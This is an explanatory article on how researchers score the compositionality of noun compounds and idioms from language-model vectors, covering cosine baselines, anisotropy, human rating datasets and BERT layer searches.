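# Measuring How Compositional a Phrase Is Inside a Language Model, and What the Scores Show About Idioms

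## What a compositionality score is

A phrase is compositional to the extent that its meaning follows from the meanings of its words and how they combine. Someone who knows the words "research" and "project" can work out what a "research project" is, but knowing "gravy" and "train" isn't enough to work out that a "gravy train" is a source of easy money. A language model represents each word it processes as a list of numbers, called a vector, and researchers can use these to compute a vector for a whole phrase. A compositionality score is a number that researchers compute from such vectors to estimate how compositional the phrase is. Most scores compare the phrase's vector with another vector that it should resemble if the phrase is literal.

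A compositionality score is useful because a system that always built a phrase's meaning from its parts would misread idioms. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (He, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "eager beaver", which such a system would take to mean an impatient rodent. Errors like this would make its translations and search results worse.

### The principle and the scale

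The idea behind the scores is older than language models. Szabó (2008), in *The Case for Compositionality*, gives the standard version of the principle of compositionality: what a complex expression means depends on what its constituents mean and on how they combine. A tacit clause adds that it depends on nothing else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) also sets out a formal version, which goes back to the logician Richard Montague. For an expression made of two parts, a and b, it reads

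m(ab) = G(m(a), m(b))

where m assigns meanings to expressions and G is one fixed function for that grammatical construction. It follows that two phrases with the same structure, whose words match in meaning one by one, must themselves match in meaning.

The principle is hard to test because it leaves open what a meaning is, what counts as a part, and what sort of function G may be. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, call it formally vacuous on its own, because a theory that treats every expression as a single part with its own meaning does not violate it. Wlodek Zadrozny proved in 1994 that, for any assignment of meanings, one can construct a compositional assignment from which the original meanings are recoverable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the new "meanings" may not really be meanings. That seems right, but applying the objection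 requires deciding what a meaning is.

For a language model, the designer of the score must choose which vector stands in for meaning, what the parts are (usually words), and which functions G to allow. The last choice matters because if G can be any function, it can be a lookup table that maps "gravy" followed by "train" to the vector for "gravy train", and every phrase in the language comes out perfectly compositional.

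The principle is also an all-or-nothing claim about a whole language, and PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, lists idioms among the reasons some philosophers give for thinking it false. A score only grades single phrases. Much of the work uses noun compounds, which are nouns made of two words. A study by He and colleagues sorted 280 English compounds into three classes. "Research project" is compositional, since both words contribute to the meaning. "Grandfather clock" is partly compositional, since it is a clock but "grandfather" doesn't have its usual meaning. "Gravy train" is idiomatic. When people rated the compounds from 0 (idiomatic) to 5 (compositional), the averages were 4.13 for the compositional class, 2.34 for the partly compositional class and 0.95 for the idiomatic class. Even the idiomatic class averaged above zero, which is a reason to treat the classes as convenient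 labels on a continuum rather than as three natural kinds.

Idiomaticity is the opposite end of the scale from compositionality, where the words do not reveal the phrase's meaning. Semantic transparency, a closely related idea, is how much of a compound's meaning a person can see in its parts. It can be judged separately for each word, so "grandfather clock" is transparent in "clock" and opaque in "grandfather". He and colleagues equate idiomaticity with semantic opacity, which causes few problems for compounds.

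Decomposability differs from compositionality in that it is the degree to which an idiom's figurative meaning can be divided among its words. Mi, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis*, use the usual pair of examples. In "spill the beans", "spill" corresponds to revealing and "beans" to secrets. In "kick the bucket", neither "kick" nor "bucket" corresponds to any part of dying. A learner of English could not predict either idiom's meaning from its words. Even the meaning of "spill the beans" can be divided this way only by someone who already knows it. An idiom can therefore be highly decomposable and still score low on compositionality, so a measure of one is not necessarily a measure of the other.

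### From words to a phrase vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as the dominant architecture in assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a starting vector for each token in a fixed table, and some models add information about the token's position. The lookup doesn't depend on context, so "train" has the same table entry in "gravy train" and "express train".

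The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has a component called attention, which brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on one token's vector at a time. Both add their output to what is already there. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update, which in words is

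vector after layer l = vector after layer l − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output

A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer. This vector is the sum of the token's entry from the table and everything the layers have added so far. A model with twelve layers therefore has thirteen vectors for each token, counting the starting one, and a researcher has to pick one or average several.

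The choice of layer matters because context has more influence on a word's vector in higher layers. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared vectors for the same word in different sentences and found that they grow less alike in the higher layers. Miletić and Schulte im Walde (2024), in their survey *Semantics of Multiword Expressions in Transformer-Based Models*, report that general information about a word is easier to extract from lower layers, while higher layers encode the sense it has in its sentence.

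Models also differ in which tokens attention can reach. BERT, which Google released in 2018 and is still popular in this research, is bidirectional, meaning that each token can draw on the words on both sides of it. It learns by filling in hidden words. The GPT and Llama models learn by predicting the next token, and their attention runs only backwards, so a token's vector cannot contain information about later tokens. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) tries to get around this limit by feeding the model the same text twice and taking vectors from the second copy.

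In Llama, given the same preceding text, "gravy" has exactly the same hidden state before "train" as before "boat", so the model can only represent the idiom "gravy train" at "train" or later. In BERT, each word's vector can depend on the other word.

A score usually needs one vector for the whole phrase, so the next step is to pool the vectors of its tokens. The usual method is to average the hidden states of the phrase's tokens, and another is to use only the last token's. BERT also places a special token at the start of its input, and Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, used that token's vector as a summary alongside an average over all tokens. He et al. found that several methods performed similarly and chose averaging because it was simple.

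Both common methods, averaging the token vectors and taking the last token's vector, have problems in left-to-right models. Averaging a two-word compound gives half the weight to the first word's vector, which cannot contain information about the second word. Springer and colleagues found that averaged vectors from the model Mistral-7B made sentences look too similar when they began alike and diverged later. Taking the last token's vector helped, but it performed badly once the researchers appended one random token to every sentence. *MEXA* (2024), which compares sentences across languages, considers a compromise, a weighted average that counts tokens at the start of a sentence less because they have little context before them.

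When a phrase's vector is the average of its hidden states, the vectors for the separate words must come from outside the phrase, for instance from each word on its own or from other sentences. The average for "gravy train" is already built from the vectors its words have in that phrase. Comparing such an average with the sum of those same vectors would give every phrase a perfect score, including idioms.

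### Localism and substitutivity

Nearly every score draws on two ideas. The first is localism, which Hupkes and colleagues define as the requirement that an expression's meaning depend only on its immediate parts and how they combine. In their example, 14 − (2 + 3), one can replace the bracket with 5 without changing the result, because nothing outside the bracket depends on how the 5 was obtained. Natural language is less local, since the meaning of a phrase often depends on the surrounding text.

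To turn localism into a score, researchers choose a composition function f, which predicts a phrase's vector r(ab) from the vectors of its two words, r(a) and r(b). The score measures how close r(ab) is to the prediction f(r(a), r(b)). Liu and Neubig define their compositionality score this way. The function f may be plain addition or a probe, a small model that researchers train to make the prediction.

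Substitutivity is the principle that replacing part of an expression with a synonym should preserve the meaning of the whole. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) recounts that by the late 1990s computational linguists were identifying non-compositional phrases by their resistance to such substitution. For vectors, the test is whether the expression's vector stays the same after the replacement.

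What a large shift in a compound's vector means depends on what was swapped. He et al. replace each word of a compound with a synonym, so that "wedding day" becomes "marriage date" and "eager beaver" becomes "restless rodent". The vector should barely move for "wedding day" but move a long way for "eager beaver", which is an idiom. They also replace the whole compound with a paraphrase, such as "hardworking person" for "eager beaver". This should barely move the vector, however idiomatic the compound is, so a large shift suggests that the model has represented the idiom badly.

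In theory, localism and substitutivity are nearly the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that free substitution of synonyms is equivalent to the local form of compositionality, as long as every constituent of a meaningful expression is itself meaningful. In practice they differ, because a localist score needs a composition function and a substitution score needs good synonyms. A poor composition function will make literal phrases look idiomatic. Good synonyms are scarce, and for "front man" the word-by-word replacement in the data of He and colleagues is "forepart woman". If the vector moves after that swap, the cause may be the oddness of the replacement as much as the idiomaticity of "front man". Liu and Neubig preferred localism partly because it doesn't need such contrasting pairs and so applies to many more kinds of phrase.

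Localism is also limited, because a low score shows only that the phrase's vector lies away from the prediction, not that it lies near the idiom's actual meaning. Comparing the idiom with a paraphrase of the whole phrase comes closer to testing that.

### A worked example, and the need for a baseline

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

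cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Because the result doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, comparing a phrase's vector with the sum of its words' vectors gives the same score as comparing it with their average.

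Suppose a model's vectors had only two coordinates, with one word at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Their sum is (1, 1). A literal phrase made of these words might lie at (0.8, 0.9). Its score is its cosine with the sum, which is 1.7 / (1.204 × 1.414), or 1.00 after rounding. An idiom made of the same words might lie at (0.9, −0.5), which gives a score of 0.4 / (1.030 × 1.414), or 0.27.

If every word and phrase is given a third coordinate of 5, the differences between them stay the same, but the sum of the words becomes (1, 1, 10), the literal phrase scores 0.995, and the idiom scores 0.978. Someone who saw only the idiom's score would conclude that the idiom was almost perfectly compositional.

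For comparison, a phrase unrelated to the two words would be at (−0.7, 0.7) before the extra coordinate is added and at (−0.7, 0.7, 5) afterward.

| Phrase | Cosine with the words' sum | Cosine after adding the shared coordinate | Rescaled against the unrelated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.84 |
| Idiom | 0.27 | 0.978 | 0.22 |
| Unrelated | 0.00 | 0.971 | 0.00 |

The third coordinate imitates the anisotropy of real models, meaning that their vectors crowd into a narrow cone, so any two have a high cosine whatever they stand for. Researchers commonly measure anisotropy by averaging the cosine over random pairs of vectors. Ethayarajh found that in the last layer of GPT-2, a left-to-right model from 2019, the average cosine between two random words was almost 1.

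Newer models are also highly anisotropic. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured 21 models at the layers relevant to their study and found average cosines from 0.86 to 0.99, with Qwen3-8B at the top of the range. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports an average cosine between unrelated questions of 0.87 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.98 for Qwen3-30B. The figure depends on which vectors are compared. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares the last hidden states of different prompts and reports only about 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model, against 0.8 for Pythia. A model's anisotropy therefore has to be measured at the same layer and with the same kind of pooling as the score, rather than looked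 up and reused. Highly anisotropic models can still perform well. The two model families that did best on the language tasks of Holmström and colleagues were also the most anisotropic.

What a raw cosine means therefore depends on what unrelated items score. Ethayarajh gives the example of a cosine of 0.95 between two uses of one word. If random words average 0, the two uses are nearly identical. If random words average 0.99, they are less alike than strangers. His remedy was to estimate a baseline for each layer from 1,000 random words and subtract it. He and colleagues went further and rescaled. They replaced each compound with random two-word expressions of similar frequency ("supermarket city" for "police car") and computed

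(s − b) / (1 − b)

where s is the similarity they cared about and b is the similarity with the random replacement. A score no better than random becomes 0 and a perfect one stays at 1. The last column of the table applies this formula to the toy phrases, and the gap between literal and idiom opens up again.

If the baseline is one number for a whole layer, it moves all the scores together without changing their order. Researchers mostly check scores against human ratings with the Spearman correlation (ρ), which measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 to 1. Because the order stays the same, such a baseline cannot change ρ. The baseline matters when interpreting a single score or comparing models and layers.

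Anisotropy can also change the order of the scores. Take a second literal phrase with a longer vector, (3, 3.2). Its cosine with (1, 1) is again 1.00. With the shared coordinate it becomes (3, 3.2, 5) and scores 0.84, well below the idiom's 0.978, only because its first two coordinates are large relative to the shared 5. Subtracting 0.971 from both scores still leaves the literal phrase below the idiom.

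Subtracting the average vector from every word and phrase before computing any cosine would fix the problem in this example, because it would remove the shared 5. Holmström and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that much of the anisotropy in real models is a common shift like this one, though *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traces much of it to a few dimensions that dominate the cosine. *IsoScore* (2021) warns that once the vectors have a mean of zero, the average cosine between random pairs looks ideal however unevenly the vectors are spread, so a low average after the subtraction doesn't show that the crowding has gone.

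## The human ratings used to check the scores

Researchers check a compositionality score by comparing its ranking of phrases with the ranking from human ratings, so errors in those ratings limit what the check can show. The most commonly used ratings for English noun compounds come from one line of work, which began with 90 compounds in 2011 and has kept roughly the same questions and the same 0-to-5 scale.

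### Rating a compound and its words

To cover the full range of literalness, Reddy, McCarthy and Manandhar (2011), in *An Empirical Study on Compositionality in Compound Nouns*, looked for compounds in which both words are literal ("swimming pool"), only the first is ("night owl"), only the second is ("zebra crossing") or neither is ("smoking gun"). They recruited raters on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each rater read five sentences containing a compound, chose the definition that fitted most of them, and scored how literal the compound was in that sense. In separate tasks, raters scored how literal each of the two words was. Thirty people did each task.

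The word ratings help explain why two compounds get similar overall ratings, because they show how much each word contributes its literal meaning. "Grandfather clock" averaged 2.64 as a whole, with 0.43 for "grandfather" and 5.00 for "clock". "Spelling bee" averaged 2.45, with 4.81 for "spelling" and 0.52 for "bee". Across the 90 compounds, a weighted sum of the two word ratings predicted the order of the whole-compound ratings almost perfectly (ρ = 0.966), compared with 0.767 for the first word's rating alone and 0.720 for the second's. One exception is "zebra crossing", which was rated only 1.25 as a whole even though its word ratings, 0.76 and 4.61, are close to those for "grandfather clock".

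Reddy and colleagues use "compositional" and "literal" interchangeably, which makes the question easier for raters but changes it slightly. Asking how literal a phrase is lowers a metaphor's score even when its meaning is easy to guess. For example, a night owl isn't an owl, and "owl" scored only 0.50, though someone who had never seen the phrase might well guess that it means a person who stays up late.

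In *Unsupervised Compositionality Prediction of Nominal Compounds*, Cordeiro, Villavicencio and colleagues (2019) kept the method and added 190 English, 180 French and 180 Portuguese compounds. Participants read three sentences that used a compound in the same sense, then gave synonyms for it. The synonyms let the researchers discard answers from people who had misunderstood the compound. Participants then answered questions such as "is a busy bee always literally a bee that is busy?" Liu and Neubig collected a separate set, the CHIP ratings, for the phrases in their study.

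### One rating per compound or one per sentence

All the compound ratings described so far are type-level, meaning that each describes an expression in general. A token-level rating describes an expression as used in a particular sentence. The difference matters for an expression like "brass ring", which can mean a prize or a ring made of brass.

*Assessing the Representations of Idiomaticity in Vector Models* (Garcia, Kramer Vieira and colleagues, 2021) presents NCTTI, a dataset of token-level ratings for the 280 English and 180 Portuguese compounds. Each compound appears in three sentences, and each English sentence had about ten raters. The class averages given earlier come from this dataset, and He and colleagues based their NCIMP sentence pairs partly on it.

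Garcia and colleagues averaged the token-level ratings for each compound, and the averages correlated with the older type-level ratings at 0.92 in English and 0.90 in Portuguese. But the three sentences for each compound use it in the same sense, so the close match doesn't show that a type-level rating is good enough for an expression whose meaning varies. Much of the correlation also comes from the gaps between the three classes. If the ratings split cleanly into equal thirds, a second set of ratings that put every compound in the right third but ordered each third at random would still reach a ρ of about 0.89. Within single classes, the English correlations were only 0.66 to 0.78. A model's score could also reach a high ρ on these compounds without ordering them correctly within any class.

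Ratings also varied between sentences that used a phrase in the same sense. "Disc jockey" averaged 1.2 in a sentence about someone who had become skilled at the job and 2.5 in a sentence about wedding equipment, although with about ten raters some of that gap is probably noise. Some raters marked "brass ring" as idiomatic even in a sentence about drawers with brass ring pulls. Garcia and colleagues suspect that the better-known meaning interfered.

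### Other ways of asking

In *Collecting and Investigating Features of Compositionality Ratings*, Schulte im Walde had five graduate students analyse 1,099 German noun compounds before rating them. The students first paraphrased each compound and listed what each word contributed to its meaning. For "Schildkröte" (turtle, literally "shield toad"), they linked "shield" to armour and protection. They also judged whether the compound was a kind of whatever its second word names, and how concrete the compound and its words were. They then rated each word's contribution from 0 to 5.

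The new average ratings correlated with older ratings of the same compounds at 0.66 to 0.79, and Schulte im Walde concludes that the extra tasks had little influence. The correlations are also consistent with a moderate influence, because rater noise and a real change in judgement would both lower them.

Most of these German compounds came from a web corpus, and the researchers selected them for properties such as how many other compounds their words appear in. Their ratings cluster towards the compositional end. The English sets contain many more idioms because their makers sought out idioms, so a correlation measured on those sets may not hold for the compounds in ordinary text.

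For English compounds written without a space, such as "pillowcase", the largest source of ratings is *LADEC* (Gagné, Spalding and Schmidtke, 2019). Raters judged meaning predictability and meaning retention on a 100-point scale. Meaning predictability is how well the meaning of "pillowcase" can be predicted from "pillow" and "case". Meaning retention is how much of the meaning of "pillow", or of "case", remains in the compound. A compound can retain the meanings of both words without being fully predictable, because the reader still has to work out how the words are related. In "olive oil" and "flu virus", for example, every word keeps its meaning, but the reader has to work out that the oil is made from olives and that the virus causes flu. Gagné and colleagues didn't simply ask how related a compound is to its parts, because even separate words such as "dog" and "bone" are related.

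LADEC has 8,956 entries but only 8,376 distinct compounds, because it lists every way of splitting a compound into two words, including wrong ones. "Bluestone", for example, appears as "blue" + "stone", "blues" + "tone" and "bluest" + "one". Anyone comparing a compound's vector with the vectors of its parts needs to remove the wrong splits first. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025), which tests embedding models on LADEC, gives the number of entries as the number of compounds.

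### Ratings of idioms

In 2017, Bulkes and Tanner published norms (average ratings) for 870 longer American English idioms, including ratings of familiarity and decomposability. Mi and colleagues compared the decomposability ratings with measurements from models, but their model data covered only 90 of the idioms.

People often disagree about how decomposable an idiom is. Mi and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Titone and Connine in which fewer than half of the idioms drew consistent judgements. One likely reason is that there may be several reasonable ways to divide an idiom's meaning among its words.

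It is also unclear how well the ratings predict the way people use idioms. According to an influential theory, speakers can rearrange decomposable idioms more freely. For example, "the question was popped by him" can still describe a marriage proposal, but "the bucket was kicked by him" no longer describes a death. Across the 90 idioms, Mi and colleagues found no significant relationship between people's decomposability ratings and the variety of constructions in which the idioms occur. The theory may be wrong, or the ratings may be too unstable to test it. Because the ratings may be unstable, a weak correlation between them and a model's measurements is also hard to interpret.

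### How rater noise limits the correlation

To compute the Spearman correlation, one ranks the phrases by human rating, ranks them again by the model's score, and takes the difference d between each phrase's two ranks. For n phrases without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Reddy and colleagues' compounds include "climate change" (rated 4.97), "search engine" (3.32), "night owl" (1.93) and "gravy train" (0.31). If ranking these four by score swaps the middle two, their rank differences are 1 and the others are 0, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Because ρ depends only on order, researchers can compare cosines between 0.97 and 0.99 with ratings between 0 and 5.

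Even a perfect score would fall short of 1, because the ratings contain noise. Suppose each rater's answer is the compound's true value plus a random error. The reliability of a single rater, r, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from the true values. It is also the correlation to expect between two raters. Averaging over k raters cancels some of the error, and the reliability of the average is

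R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A score that matched the true values exactly would correlate with the average rating at √R, the noise ceiling, where R is the reliability of that average. If the correlation between two raters is r = 0.5 and there are three raters, R = 1.5/2 = 0.75 and the ceiling is about 0.87. A score that correlated with those ratings at 0.80 would therefore reach about 92% of the ceiling.

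The table applies the formula to the published agreement figures. The results are approximate because the formula assumes ordinary correlations rather than rank correlations. The agreement figures in the last three rows are Krippendorff's α, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

| Ratings | Single-rater agreement | Ratings averaged | Reliability of the average | Noise ceiling |
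|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.50 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Reddy and colleagues, whole compounds | 0.52 | 28 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Cordeiro and colleagues, Portuguese | 0.44 | 32 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Garcia and colleagues, English, one sentence | 0.22–0.30 | 10 | 0.75–0.82 | 0.86–0.90 |
| Garcia and colleagues, English, three sentences pooled | 0.22–0.30 | 31 | 0.90–0.93 | 0.95–0.96 |

Random noise is therefore unlikely to explain a low correlation with the type-level ratings. It matters more for single sentences, but the agreement figures for those are not very reliable, because Garcia and colleagues computed them from the two or three raters who had the most sentences in common.

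Cordeiro and colleagues propose a much lower limit for the Portuguese compounds. One expert rated all of them twice, a month apart, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.77. They call this a qualitative upper bound for automatic prediction. But a model's scores are compared with averages over about 32 people, which are steadier than one person's ratings, so the correlation could exceed 0.77 without anything being wrong.

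The calculation treats everything that raters share as truth, so averaging preserves any bias they have in common. Agreement also depends on which answers the researchers keep. Reddy and colleagues discarded raters whose answers correlated negatively with other people's, and for raters with middling agreement they dropped answers more than 1.5 points from the average. This removes careless work but can also remove honest disagreement. Cordeiro and colleagues suggest this filtering as one reason their own ratings varied more, with an average standard deviation of about 1.2 for the new English compounds against 0.99 in the older set.

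### The middle of the scale

Cordeiro and colleagues found that raters in all three languages disagree most about partly compositional compounds. The scale explains part of this, because an average close to 5 is possible only if nearly everyone answers 4 or 5, while an average of 2.5 can mean that everyone chose 2 or 3, or that half chose 0 and half chose 5. "Silver screen" averaged 2.38 with a standard deviation of 1.63. Reddy and colleagues suggest that such cases reflect either ambiguity or differences of opinion, so the average may be a score that few raters would agree with.

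The order of compounds in the middle of the scale is uncertain. "Grandfather clock" averaged 2.64 with a standard deviation of 1.32, which gives a standard error of 0.25 for about 28 raters. "Front runner" averaged 2.66 and "blame game" 2.72, so a new group of raters could easily rank these three differently. The standard error for "climate change" was only about 0.03. Spearman correlation ignores this difference in certainty, so swapping "grandfather clock" and "front runner" lowers a model's score as much as swapping two neighbours whose order is certain. A ceiling calculated for the whole scale is therefore too high for the partly compositional compounds alone.

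### Frequency and the ratings

In the older English sets, more common compounds tend to have higher ratings. Schulte im Walde reports a correlation between frequency and compositionality of 0.579 for Reddy and colleagues' 90 compounds and 0.385 for the extended set of 280. Cordeiro and colleagues had suspected that less compositional compounds would be more common, because people would need to be familiar with an idiom to understand it. The correlation was 0.598 for their French compounds, a non-significant 0.109 for their Portuguese compounds, and −0.075 for a German set of 244 concrete compounds.

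How researchers chose the compounds probably explains some of this. Literal compounds such as "bank account" and "credit card" are very common, while a search for idioms turns up rarer phrases such as "shrinking violet". Familiarity may also make a compound feel more transparent. *The English spaced compound word database* (Riedmann, Juhasz and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings for 1,162 compounds such as "coffee table" and a strong association between familiarity and transparency. The relationship seems to be reversed for idioms, since Mi and colleagues found that people rated more frequent idioms as less decomposable.

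Ranking the 90 compounds by frequency alone would give a ρ of about 0.58. If a model's scores have a similar correlation, much of it might come from frequency. Schulte im Walde recommends that new collections at least balance their compounds across frequency ranges, and that researchers using existing collections report results for subsets of similar compounds as well as for the whole set.

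## Comparing a compound's vector with the vectors of its words

The oldest kind of compositionality score measures how close a compound's vector is to the vectors of its words. Researchers used it years before BERT, with vectors that stay the same in every sentence. On English compounds, those older vectors still do about as well as BERT's.

Reddy and colleagues describe two families of methods in use by 2011. One relied on fixedness, because the words of an idiom tend to occur together and resist changes. This suits verbal idioms better than noun compounds, since even literal compounds allow little variation. The other family compared the meaning of a phrase with the meanings of its words. For noun compounds, such methods generally used only one word, usually the second. Reddy and colleagues used both, because their human ratings of a whole compound depended on both. If c is the compound's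 vector and a and b are the vectors of its words, the simplest versions of their scores are

ADD = cos(c, a) + cos(c, b)

MULT = cos(c, a) × cos(c, b)

COMB = ADD + MULT

They also tried combining the two words' vectors first and then comparing the result with the compound's vector, and this did slightly better. Adding worked better than multiplying in both approaches.

The two additive approaches are closely related. If a and b both have length 1, then

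cos(c, a + b) = (cos(c, a) + cos(c, b)) / √(2 + 2cos(a, b))

The numerator is ADD, and the denominator grows as the two words become more similar to each other. For example, if a compound's two cosines add up to 1, the score is 0.71 when its words are unrelated (cos(a, b) = 0) and 0.58 when cos(a, b) = 0.5. In practice this rarely makes much difference. Cordeiro and colleagues found that scores from the two approaches correlated at 0.97 for English.

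### Storing each compound as one word

Cordeiro and colleagues carried out the largest test of these scores with static embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. They first joined each compound in the corpus into a single token, so that "monkey business" became "monkey_business" and would get its own vector. They then trained models that build a token's vector from the words that occur near it. Some models count the neighbouring words, while others, such as word2vec, train a small neural network to predict them.

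Next they scaled the two words' vectors to length 1, because a vector's length mostly reflects how common the word is, and combined them:

prediction = β × head + (1 − β) × modifier

The head is the compound's main noun, which comes second in English, and the modifier is the other word. With β = 1/2, both words have equal weight in the prediction. The score is the cosine between the prediction and the compound's own vector.

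Across 228 models per language, the best correlation with human ratings was 0.726 for 180 English compounds, 0.702 for French and 0.602 for Portuguese. On Reddy and colleagues' 90 compounds, the best correlation was 0.812, up from the 0.714 they had reached. Choosing the best of 228 results somewhat overstates performance, so Cordeiro and colleagues took the model that did best on the 180 English compounds and tested it on 100 new ones. Its correlation was 0.733, so overfitting is unlikely to explain its earlier score.

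Using only the head lowered the English result to 0.555, and using only the modifier lowered it to 0.677. Choosing β separately for each compound to maximize its cosine gave 0.730 in English but slightly worsened the French and Portuguese results. Equal weighting is hard to improve on, even though the meaning of "flea market" clearly comes more from "market" than from "flea".

The scores match human ratings less well among compounds that are similarly compositional than across the full range. Cordeiro and colleagues pooled the 540 compounds from the three languages and split them into thirds by human rating. Their best word2vec models reached a correlation of 0.66 on the full set, but only 0.32 within the most compositional third and 0.16 within the most idiomatic. The score can separate "ivory tower" from "access road", but it is a poor guide to which of two idioms is more idiomatic.

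Frequency may also explain some of the agreement, since common compounds tend to get higher human ratings. The word2vec scores correlated with the compounds' frequency at 0.50. The scores from GloVe, another static model, correlated more strongly with frequency (0.68) than with the human ratings (0.63).

### Comparing a phrase with its sentence

A static vector gives "cutting edge" the same score in a sentence about knives as in one about technology. In *Geometry of Compositionality*, Gong, Bhat and Viswanath (2016) addressed this by comparing the phrase with the words around it, based on the idea that a phrase's words fit their surroundings when the phrase is literal. Words such as "sharp" and "tool" tend to appear near a literal cutting edge, and words such as "technology" and "competitive" near a figurative one.

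The method takes the static vectors of the sentence's content words, typically 10 to 20 of them, and uses principal component analysis to find the few directions that account for most of their variation. About three are usually enough. These directions span a subspace, which is like a plane through the origin but can have more dimensions. The method then projects the phrase's vector onto the subspace by finding the nearest point in it. The score is the cosine between the phrase's vector and this projection. It is 1 if the vector lies in the subspace and 0 if the vector is at right angles to it.

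Gong and colleagues collected 104 English phrases that can be literal or idiomatic, with a context for each use. Their best version classified 86.1% of the uses correctly. When they kept the same word vectors but replaced the subspaces for both the phrase and its context with plain averages, accuracy fell to 82.7%, so most of the success came from comparing the phrase with its context rather than from the subspaces. The method also needs some labelled examples to set the score below which a phrase counts as idiomatic.

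This score measures how well the phrase's words suit the topic. Phrases whose words suit the topic are usually literal, but not always. In a sentence about railway consultants riding the gravy train, "train" fits the topic well, but the phrase is still an idiom.

### Searching through BERT

BERT has no stored vector for "gravy train", or even for "gravy", which its tokenizer splits into three pieces. Researchers have to build the compound's vector from hidden states, and there are many ways to do this. Miletić and Schulte im Walde (2023), in *A Systematic Search for Compound Semantics in Pretrained BERT Architectures*, tried 41,496 settings on the 280 English compounds.

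They collected up to 1,000 web sentences for each compound and ran them through the base version of BERT without any further training. From each sentence they took five vectors:

- the modifier's vector
- the head's vector
- a compound vector, which pools those two
- a context vector, which pools all the other words in the sentence
- the vector of the special token that BERT places at the start

They compared these in 19 ways. Ten were plain cosines between two of the vectors. The other nine used each of ADD, MULT and COMB to compare the two words with the compound vector, the context vector and the special token. They tried each comparison on 91 spans of adjacent layers and with 24 combinations of smaller choices, such as whether to average the cosines from each sentence or average the vectors before computing a cosine.

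The best correlation, 0.706, came from comparing each word's vector with the context vector, using layer 1 alone and 1,000 sentences per compound. That comparison leaves out the compound vector, and no setting that included it got above 0.666.

Geometry explains why the compound vector adds so little. When it is the average of the two word vectors and these have equal length, its cosine with either word is

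√((1 + cos(a, b)) / 2)

This depends only on how similar the two words' vectors are to each other, so it adds no separate information about the compound's meaning. The context vector does, because sentences about health insurance are likely to mention illness and premiums, whereas sentences about gravy trains seldom mention food or railways. Using the context in this way is close to the idea behind Gong and colleagues' method, although BERT's word vectors already contain some information from the context.

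The choice of layer mattered almost as much as the choice of vectors. Averaged over all the other settings, layer 1 alone gave a correlation of 0.373, the highest of any span. The last four layers, a common default in earlier work, never got above 0.248. Other choices mattered less. The best result was 0.622 with 10 sentences per compound and 0.689 with 100, and summing vectors instead of averaging them made almost no difference.

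A later study, *Modeling the Evolution of English Noun Compounds with Feature-Rich Diachronic Compositionality Prediction* (Miletić and Schulte im Walde, 2025), suggests why early layers do best. As the layers mix in more context, the vectors of words in the same sentence become harder to tell apart. After one layer, the vector for "gravy" may still look out of place in a sentence about government contracts, but after twelve it has taken in too much of the context to stand out. The explanation is plausible, though the study offers it only as a hypothesis.

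The correlation was also higher for compounds whose heads have few dictionary senses. It averaged 0.30 across all settings for the 20% of compounds whose heads have the fewest senses, compared with about 0.14 for the full set. A word with many senses has a less definite vector, which makes it harder to tell whether the compound uses the word's ordinary meaning.

The 0.706 correlation needs some caution because it is the highest of 41,496 results on the same 280 compounds, with none held back for a final test. The five best settings differ only in details and their correlations all round to 0.706, so it isn't a lone fluke. The lowest result, −0.649, came from comparing the context vector with the special token's vector, neither of which stands for the compound or its words. The special token can pick up information about the compound through attention. Still, such a strong correlation from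 an indirect comparison suggests that literal and idiomatic compounds may occur in different kinds of sentences. If so, some of the 0.706 may come from the sentences rather than from anything BERT represents about the compounds. Removing the compound from each sentence and recomputing the indirect comparison would help to settle this.

Even taken at face value, BERT's best result only roughly equals the 0.726 that Cordeiro and colleagues obtained with static embeddings, and the comparison is loose because their figure covers 180 of the 280 compounds. Garcia and colleagues had earlier reached only 0.37 with BERT by comparing each compound's vectors in and out of context, so much of BERT's apparent weakness was due to how researchers used its vectors.

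### German compounds and older English

A search this large should be repeated on other data. In *Probing BERT for German Compound Semantics*, Miletić, Schmid and Schulte im Walde (2025) applied the most important parts of the search to 868 German compounds, rated for how much each word contributes to the whole. German compounds are written as one word, and the tokenizer might have cut them in places that don't match their parts, so they split each compound in two before giving it to a German version of BERT.

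For the German compounds, the best settings again compared a word with its context, and layer 1 again had the highest average correlation for both modifiers and heads. The correlations were much lower than in English, at 0.332 for modifiers (0.553 in English) and 0.433 for heads (0.645 in English). BERT also did clearly worse than older vectors based on counts of neighbouring words, which had reached 0.490 and 0.590 on the same German compounds.

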